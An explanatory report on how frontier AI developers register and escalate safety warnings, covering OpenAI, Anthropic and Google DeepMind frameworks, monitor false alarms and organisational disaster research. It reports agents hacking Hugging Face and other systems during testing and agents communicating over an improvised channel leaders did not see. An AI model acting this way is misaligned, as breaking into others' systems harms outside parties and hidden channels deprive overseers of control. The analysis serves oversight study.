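# How AI developers' internal information processes register external safety risks

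## How a warning travels inside an AI company

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, so they are usually the first to have evidence that a model could hurt someone. Their response depends on who notices the problem, whom that person tells, and who is allowed to stop the work.

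California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute deals with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. External safety risk is much broader and includes any possible harm from a developer's models to people or organisations outside the company. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real-world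 systems during pre-release testing.

A safety signal is any observation, even a minor one, that bears on such a risk. It can be a test result, a tester's unease, a user's complaint or an employee's email. OpenAI later reported that in June 2026 a security tool raised an alert about port sweeps inside its research systems, meaning that something was trying one network entry point after another. The alert counted as a safety signal even though no one had yet worked out what it meant.

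### Six steps from signal to lesson

A warning can protect people outside the company only if people inside it carry the warning through several steps, each of which can fail in its own way.

1. Someone observes it. Failure here means that nobody is looking, or that the instruments don't reach the right place. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers who build on its models, describes an automatic check on whether an agent is following its user's instructions. The check covers requests that arrive through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. Requests through another interface fall outside it, although other safety checks still apply to them.

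2. Someone interprets it as a danger. Most odd behaviour in software is a bug, so "probably a bug" is a sensible first guess, and a real danger can sit under that label for weeks. Some harms also look like nothing in particular one case at a time. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives large-scale manipulation and psychological harm as examples: rules that react to single incidents can overlook them, and the post suggests grouping related incidents and judging their severity together.

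3. Someone reports it. Escalation means passing a signal to someone with more authority to act on it, which is more than mentioning it to a colleague. The failure is silence, or a report that stops at a person who can do nothing. Employees who eventually complain to outsiders have usually tried the inside route. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the matter internally. (That figure is no guide to how many employees never spoke up at all.) Signals also stall between teams. One OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages over an improvised channel in late May 2026, yet, as the company recounts in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the channel's existence was not apparent to the leaders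 handling a related security incident on July 5.

4. A person with authority weighs it. Decision rights are the rules on who may stop, delay or approve a training run, a test or a release. At this step a signal can land in front of people who hold no such right, or arrive so condensed that they can't judge it. The alerts that OpenAI sends customers about their agents give at most a category of concern, with no transcript, and a customer who wants to know what happened has to dig through the application's own records.

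5. The company acts. It may act too late, or repair whatever broke and leave the cause alone. Sometimes the decision is right and nothing happens. OpenAI's guide has a small example: when an alert marks a request as paused, the system has registered a block, but this does not confirm that the agent actually stopped, and it does not reverse what the agent had already done.

6. The company keeps the lesson. Failure at this step shows up later, when the same problem returns and nobody remembers the first time. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets frontier AI laws, staff may hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (the letters stand for general-purpose AI) is firmer about records: developers that sign it undertake to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years.

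A chain like this is less reliable than any single step in it. If each of the first five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a signal leads to action about 59% of the time (0.9^5). With two separate signals of the same danger, the chance that at least one leads to action rises to about 83%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because the second signal often goes to the same duty desk and executive as the first, and whatever stopped one will tend to stop the other.

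### Who sees what

Companies divide the work differently, but a typical frontier developer looks roughly like this:

| Who | Main job | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training teams | Build and train models | Training logs, scores, strange behaviour in their own runs | Other teams' runs; what users later do with the model |
| Evaluation and alignment teams | Test for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour | Test results, samples of a model's reasoning | Anything the tests leave out |
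| Security staff on call | Answer alerts at any hour | Network and login activity | Whether a model's behaviour is normal for that test; what researchers noticed last month |
| Product teams | Turn models into products | Usage, complaints, outages | Research models that never ship |
| User-safety reviewers | Read flagged conversations and accounts | Individual cases | How common the pattern is; the training choices behind it |
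| Chief executive | Settles launches, budgets and disputes | Summaries, recommendations, rivals' moves | Raw evidence, and doubts that dropped out of the summary |
| Board | Oversees the executives | Periodic reports, mostly from management | What management left out |

At some developers, parts of this process hardly exist, or outsiders can't tell whether they do. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts graded nine companies. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported having a Safety Center with ten or more technical staff who work on immediate product safety. The panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not answer the survey. OpenAI's employees can read summaries of the test results and recommendations that its internal review group handles, within confidentiality limits, and Anthropic's policy is to share unredacted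 risk reports with a large number of employees. These documents mostly describe finished work, so they give a security engineer little help in responding to a new alert.

Risk specialists want different people to build a product and to judge its dangers. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, the executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risks their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors how they manage those risks. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the system is adequate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows a similar split from other industries. In it, a chief risk officer advises and challenges senior management without making the risk decisions, and a central risk team prepares the information that management and the board read. This gives the team a lot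 of power, because the chief executive and the board can weigh only what is in its summary.

The authority to make decisions is clearest for releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety documents of 12 companies. Ten earned at least half marks for explaining how they make go/no-go decisions, while nine earned a quarter of the marks or less for naming who is responsible for a given risk.

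Those scores rate written documents, and actual practice could be better or worse. The gap still matters for warnings. Release decisions follow a schedule, with a meeting and an agenda, but signals can appear on any day, often during a test or training run when no launch is near. Somebody then has to know whether the engineer on duty is allowed to shut the system down.

### Misses and false alarms

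Any warning system sometimes misses a real danger and sometimes raises a false alarm about one that isn't there. OpenAI says its own monitor can overlook problems and can flag legitimate activity, so a flagged case needs a review before anyone concludes that there is a problem.

Unless a company gets better at telling danger from noise, more caution reduces missed dangers only by adding false alarms. In an invented example, a developer runs 10,000 agent tasks a week, ten of which are dangerous, and a monitor gives each task a suspicion score. With a low threshold for raising a flag, the monitor catches nine of the ten dangerous tasks but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, about 200. Staff then have 209 flags to review, of which roughly one in 23 is real. If they raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.2% of harmless tasks, they have about 20 false alarms and can review the flags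 in a morning, but the monitor catches only six dangerous tasks and misses four.

Flagging more cases out of caution can backfire. Reviewers who have found nothing in 22 of 23 flags start to skim, and then they miss real problems that the monitor flagged.

Reducing both errors requires better information, which could come from a monitor that separates the two groups more sharply, reviewers who know what the test was supposed to do, or a second source to check against. In the invented example, that would mean catching nine dangerous tasks with only 20 false alarms. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the kinds of behaviour involved. This is probably real progress, but confirming it would also require showing that the false alarm rate held steady, since flagging more of everything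 also raises recall.

When a company lacks better information, it has to choose which error it prefers. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In doing so, it accepts some false alarms (safeguards a model may not have needed) to avoid missing a real danger.

### When the harm falls on someone else

How cautious to be depends on the loss from each kind of error, and for external risks the company and the public do not face the same losses. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of F, say a week's delay, a miss causes a loss of M, and acting on the signal prevents the harm. If the danger is real with probability p, the average loss is p × M from ignoring the signal and (1 − p) × F from acting on it. Acting therefore has the smaller average loss whenever p is greater than F / (F + M).

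If a needless delay causes 1 unit of loss (F) and a missed danger causes 99 units of harm (M), it makes sense to act on a 1% chance of danger. But if the company bears the whole loss from the delay and only 9 of the 99 units of harm, with strangers bearing the rest, a company counting only its own losses should wait until the chance reaches 10%. This threshold is ten times as high, even though nobody has lied or been careless. Lawsuits, regulation, reputation and conscience all shift some of the other 90 units back onto the company, but how much they shift is an empirical question.

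A company's definition of risk also matters here. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could follow ISO 31000 faithfully and still rank a delayed launch as a greater risk than an injury to a stranger, if its objectives are written that way.

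External harm is also harder to notice. When a product goes down, dashboards show it and customers complain within minutes. Harm to people outside the company triggers no alert inside it unless someone has set up a way to learn of it. OpenAI said the breach of Hugging Face did not affect OpenAI's own customer data, product functionality or availability, so the metrics a product team watches would have looked normal throughout.

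People who study or run these companies disagree about how well warnings lead to action, and they hold broadly three views. Developers say the process works well enough, because formal gates stop a model until it has passed certain tests, and careful release in steps reveals problems the tests missed. The organisational view is that warnings get lost through the ordinary division of work, even when nobody hides anything, because the person who saw the sign and the person who could have acted on it sit in different teams. The incentive view is that pay, targets, launch dates and dependence on investors bias what people report and how their superiors interpret it. These views can all be partly true, but they imply different evidence. If the developers are right, the same kind of miss should not keep recurring. If ordinary organisation is the main problem, companies should sometimes stop releases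 needlessly as well as miss real risks. If incentives are the main problem, the errors should tend to favour shipping.

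## The developers' case: thresholds, review groups and learning from release

Because no company can treat every odd test result as an emergency, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tried to decide in advance which results would justify holding back a model. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities each company tests for and the steps it takes when a model reaches a threshold.

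There is a good argument for working this way, because in principle it removes several of the ways a warning can get lost. If executives agree on a threshold months before any model comes near it, nobody has to debate what counts as dangerous just before a launch. A tester who gets a worrying score doesn't have to recognise the danger, because the threshold already defines what counts as dangerous, or find the courage to speak up, because the score goes into a report anyway. People who did not build the product read the report, and an identifiable executive decides.

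Because tests miss some problems, developers also rely on iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and improving the safeguards as problems appear in use. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argues that society and AI adapt to each other, that prediction is hard, and that measuring what happens in practice is likely to be very informative. It gives the example of employment, where AI's effects have been hard to foresee partly because models' strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. OpenAI likewise treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people will eventually get a model to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the goal of having an internal attack team find more ways around the company's safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined, which suggests that the outsiders may still be ahead.

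Real use can reveal faults that testing before launch misses. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A company that runs 10,000 test conversations before launch has about a 90% chance of seeing no instance. After launch, with a million conversations a day, the fault occurs about ten times daily. If users complain or a monitor flags the cases, the company can fix the fault within a week, but by then about seventy people will have received the bad advice.

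Learning from release therefore suits harms that are individually limited, that somebody notices, and that the company can stop. It is no use for a pandemic. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it reserves its thresholds for harms that would be immediate or beyond remedy, and that are also plausible, measurable, severe, and impossible to bring about in the same way without frontier AI. The company also acknowledges that, for new kinds of severe harm, it may need strong safeguards against events that have never happened. The developers' case therefore relies on thresholds for disasters too harmful to learn from by experience, and on release in steps for most other risks.

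### OpenAI: from test score to decision

The current *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company was looking to revise it by August 2026. The framework covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High threshold, at which a model would significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, at which it could create a danger with no ready precedent. A model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

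OpenAI describes a routine that goes roughly as follows.

1. Staff run automated tests, each with an indicative score that the company sets beforehand. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it.

2. Staff compile a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that affects how to read them. The framework leaves open which team writes it.

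3. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

4. For a model over a threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report. This covers the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the risk that would remain, and any notable limits of the information. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different conditions.

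5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

6. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

The SAG should be reasonably independent of the people who built the model, but it is much less independent of the chief executive. OpenAI's leadership picks the SAG's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, and can decide without it (under the framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster"). The SAG is also supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

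The SSC has considerable powers, but it has to know when to use them. OpenAI commits to giving the committee visibility into the process, though the framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to tell the committee when the leadership has overruled the SAG.

In August 2026 the routine led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra, then an upcoming model. Tests over a few days had shown large advances in Astra's hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. The pause was to last until the work met stricter security controls, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that it was still in place on August 18. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

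This is probably the best public evidence for the developers' view. Testers reported a score in a listed category, and within days the company made a costly decision, which it announced straight away. But this was also close to the easiest possible case, because the signal was a test result, the category was already in the framework, and the Hugging Face breach had put everyone on alert a few weeks earlier.

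Many signals have no score attached. OpenAI covers these in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how it complies with frontier AI laws. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC legally responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited legally responsible for compliance with the EU's code. The Irish company's board oversees the most serious risks for European purposes.

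The same framework outlines an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI says it can learn of a potential incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket, a regulator or the press. Under the plan, staff assess whether it qualifies as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Investigators then look for the root cause, and the company determines whether it must notify an authority. Cybersecurity incidents have a separate plan, and a model's hack of another company during a test could plausibly fall under either.

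OpenAI has a written channel for dangers that arise in day-to-day work. Its public description leaves out severity levels, job titles and internal deadlines, the details that matter most for a warning, though the plan itself may contain them. The only matter the framework commits OpenAI to bring to the SSC is a material change to the framework itself.

### Anthropic: periodic reports and a trust

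OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel an earlier Anthropic policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Version 3.4 of that policy, in force since July, centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. Each report covers all publicly available models, plus internal models that pose certain kinds of risk significantly greater than those covered in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

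Two of the policy's four thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. A third concerns models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work. The fourth concerns models that automate research, especially AI research.

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The feedback shows directors where staff disagreed.

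Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Ordinary decisions don't need its consent, but the board and the Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already present from other companies' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the reports also let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even when the company decides to go ahead.

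Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, protecting people who report from retaliation, and updating the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. Since early 2026 employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This probably brings up concerns that formal reporting would miss, because someone who is unsure whether a rule applies may never file a report.

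These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though Anthropic is following the policy has a less obvious way to raise that concern, although some employees can do so through internal review of the Risk Reports.

### Google DeepMind: alert thresholds and several councils

Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, published in April, sets Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant harm in some of these domains.

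Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a critical level so that a fast-improving model doesn't pass the critical level between two assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, the company also needs a safety case before general release or high-risk internal use. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

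The framework is less clear about who judges that argument, referring only to "the appropriate governance function". Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures, but no council, committee or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new lower tier and tighter security but calls the governance section thin.

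Google (2026), in a progress report on responsible AI, describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates research, projects and collaborations. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King co-chair that council, which also monitors emerging risks and reviews safety assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025). Because board members sit with managers on the AGI Futures Council, news might reach the board faster than it would through a quarterly paper. It is hard to tell from outside how the three bodies relate.

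| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Staff, team unspecified, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Internal specialists, in a Risk Report | Staff who run the early warning tests and write any safety case |
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | Responsibility and Safety Council, among others |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case rests on marginal risk | Launch Review forum for model releases; for residual risk, an unnamed "governance function" |
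| What reaches the board | Visibility into the process, plus whatever its committee asks for | Each approved report with internal feedback; quarterly news of alleged breaches | Whatever goes to the AGI Futures Council, where some directors sit |

### How the documents score

In a December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, assessed these texts and nine others against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the passage behind it and suggested an improvement.

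The twelve companies all scored poorly, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of their commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this hypothetical company was widest for risk governance, at 20% against 75%. Risk governance includes decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow from established precedents in other industries, whereas some risk analysis needs methods that people are still developing. If so, low scores for governance are harder to excuse than low scores for risk analysis.

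The study also scored companies on whether they had an executive risk officer, who could challenge the chief executive's reading of the evidence. The median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning their frameworks contained no evidence that anyone separate from management checks whether the process works.

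Anthropic's high mark needs some qualification because its Responsible Scaling Officer helps make the decisions that a risk officer is meant to challenge. Under the current policy, the officer oversees implementation, interprets the rules, receives complaints about breaches and approves decisions jointly with the chief executive. Anthropic partly compensates for this through reports to the board and the Trust and alternative recipients for complaints.

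The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is a good one, and they involve a good deal of judgement. They are also a year old and predate Anthropic's rewrite, Google's governance section and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so some would change today. Google's score probably wouldn't change by much, because it added only a single paragraph.

### Dangers outside the list

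A company with thresholds tests for risks it has already thought of. In the SaferAI study, most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and the researchers found that frameworks concentrate on a few fixed categories of risk.

In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework*, on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company kept rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse. A year later OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be true, but the *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for signs that a chatbot is manipulating its users, so these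 signs do not go to the SAG automatically, and somebody has to notice a pattern and decide that it matters.

The severity threshold creates a similar gap. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach did not cause harm on that scale, although hacking is one of the framework's three categories. A model far below the Critical level can still break into servers.

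All three developers reply that their frameworks are only one part of their safety work. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and that other measures address lesser harms. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and Google to its wider responsibility practices. This division is reasonable, because sending every possible harm to a company's most senior review group would soon overwhelm it. But none of the three frameworks describes in nearly as much detail who reviews and who decides about lesser harms, so outsiders mostly have to trust that a good process exists.

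### Dangers before release

Deployment is also the main trigger for the three routines, with exceptions. OpenAI's framework covers agents deployed only internally if they are a substantial step up in capability. It also requires safeguards for Critical models during development, and lets staff select a model for testing mid-development if forecasts suggest it could already be dangerous. Google does its full assessment before a new model's first external release. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, but its safeguards for the AI research and misalignment domain also cover high-risk internal uses. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

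Thresholds, review groups and learning from release do not easily cover a model that is still being tested and has not been deployed even inside the company. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were at that stage when they hacked outside systems in 2026.

OpenAI has largely conceded the point. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results had underscored growing risks and added urgency to its work on safeguards at every stage of training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and release. Iterative deployment is an argument for releasing products to people who chose to use them, so it doesn't justify exposing Hugging Face, which had not made that choice. A defender of the developers' view could still call OpenAI's response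 the step-by-step learning that developers promised.

### Thresholds that move

Agreeing on a threshold early helps only if people can still recognise it when they get close. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force. In the same update, it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

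Anthropic clarified its new definition of the research threshold in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, a model crosses the threshold only if overall progress speeds up to about double the earlier rate, or if models could fully replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. It isn't enough for AI tools to make research dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that the existing trend may continue if other factors are slowing progress.

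The reasoning is sensible, but the definition also affects oversight. Outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a model over this threshold, so whenever Anthropic changes the wording, it also changes when outsiders must see the evidence. To its credit, Anthropic publishes each version with a log of changes. The SaferAI researchers complained that without such logs, outsiders cannot tell an honest correction from a weakened commitment.

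Competitors' behaviour can also change the standards a developer applies. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy lets it relax its requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's. Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges whether a misuse risk is acceptable. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did, but Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February.

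Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The strength of this argument depends on whether the others would carry on and how much good the careful company does by staying in front. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or that all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Outside those cases, a warning about a serious danger could pass through every stage of the process and convince everyone who reads it without changing the company's plans.

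### Paper and practice

Developers can also fail to follow their own rules. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Weak testing matters more than a three-day delay, because a model that scores below its real ability can cross a threshold without anyone noticing. One remedy was to test every six months instead of every three, which the company said would avoid rushed work.

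That Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them counts in its favour. An outsider would probably never have found them.

A framework can also be so unspecific that a developer can reorganize the work without changing the text. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told the technology site TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Either arrangement would be compatible with the *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't specify who writes the Capabilities Report. Only people inside OpenAI can judge whether the reports the SAG receives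 are now better or worse.

OpenAI promises legal and compliance reviews and an assessment of its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year. Anthropic goes further and commits to an outside review of its compliance roughly every year. That review is limited to procedure, so the reviewers would check whether the chief executive and the board received the required Risk Report, but not whether the report included the testers' concerns.

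## The organisational case: warnings are lost without anyone hiding them

A report can omit a tester's concern even though nobody meant to hide it. The tester may have mentioned it to a colleague who assumed everyone knew, or a team leader may have cut it to fit the summary onto one page. Sociologists have studied such losses since the 1970s, mostly in mines, chemical plants and space agencies. They mainly blame two features that every large organisation needs: specialisation, which means each person knows only a small part of the whole, and hierarchy, which makes the people at the top depend on summaries.

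### Dangers that build up unnoticed

The sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into large accidents in Britain between 1965 and 1975. He noticed that the disasters had usually been developing for years, a time he called the incubation period. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out the sequence he proposed. At first, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs pile up, and people overlook or misread them. Then something sets off the disaster and shows that their beliefs were wrong. After the rescue and the inquiry, people revise those beliefs.

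One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid down a hillside in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. According to a University of Oxford article on the political scientist Iain McLean's research, the waste had been piling up above underground springs for fifty years, and the authorities ignored many warnings that it was unstable.

Turner found several reasons why people miss such signs. They hold fixed beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a smaller problem that hides the larger one. The information may be too complicated, or scattered among too many people. Precautions go out of date, and staff stop following them. People are also reluctant to believe the worst. *Disaster Incubation*, an introduction to the idea, points out that the factors involved need not be secret, since people may be partly aware of them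 but neglect them or feel that nothing can be done.

Turner's essay in Kunreuther's *Risk* (1982) discusses the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. The official inquiry described the company, Nypro, as safety conscious and found that it had not put production before safety. Yet the plant held over 360,000 gallons of flammable liquids on a site licensed for 8,500, and workers had made a major repair with limited design, inspection and testing. In Turner's view, hardly anyone at the company seems to have imagined such an explosion, so it had not responded badly to the risk of one.

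If Turner was right, outsiders who know that a developer is sincere about safety still know little about whether its staff have thought of the danger that matters. He also noted that powerful groups decide which hazards an organisation recognises. At an AI company, they do this partly by choosing which capabilities its safety framework lists. Turner suggested that organisations coordinate partly because their decision-makers agree to neglect the same things, which would leave a warning about any of those things with no obvious recipient.

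### Conclusions travel upward, doubts do not

Even when someone notices a problem, the managers above them rarely see what that person saw. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958) introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence.

In an invented example, a tester reviews 40 runs of an agent and finds three odd network connections. Two have innocent explanations. The tester writes that the third was probably a configuration error, but that the logs are too incomplete to be sure. In a weekly note, the team leader reports "three network anomalies, probably configuration". The head of department shortens this to "minor configuration issues", and executives at the launch meeting are told that there are no blocking problems. Each person summarises the previous account fairly, but the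 team leader's note has already left out the incomplete logs, which might have led an executive to ask for another day's work.

An executive who receives a conclusion without the evidence can't easily judge whether it is right, and mostly has to judge whether the sender is reliable. March and Simon expected people to summarise earlier and more heavily when the evidence is complicated and the organisation has no good vocabulary for it. Strange behaviour by a new AI model fits that description well. There is no standard term for an agent that leaves notes for other agents, so the first person to describe it may call it a bug, and everyone above them will then hear it described that way.

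Companies need summaries because executives don't have time to read every log. They can try to make sure that the doubts still reach the people in charge, as Anthropic does by sending its board the internal feedback on each Risk Report, but this helps only once a concern is in a formal report.

Uncertainty absorption can also exaggerate a danger. After three summaries, a tentative sign that a model might help with cyberattacks can become "the model is dangerous" and cause a needless delay. The organisational view therefore predicts both overstated and understated risks.

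### The Challenger launch

Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, cite Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as events that pushed researchers towards explanations like Turner's. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the shuttle's loss in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from one of the booster rockets through a joint that two rubber rings should have sealed. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching because of the cold.

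Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and interviewing the people involved. She argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people had concluded that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. In her account, a long series of ordinary engineering decisions had made the danger look acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

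The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten about 0.05 inches into a ring 0.28 inches thick. In tests, a ring with a cut nearly twice as deep still sealed, and a second ring sat behind the first, so NASA accepted the risk and kept flying. Vaughan found that this cycle repeated: a sign of danger, a formal acknowledgement, an analysis, a formal acceptance of the risk, and another flight. By 1985 engineers expected some damage and mainly asked whether the latest case was within the range they had already accepted.

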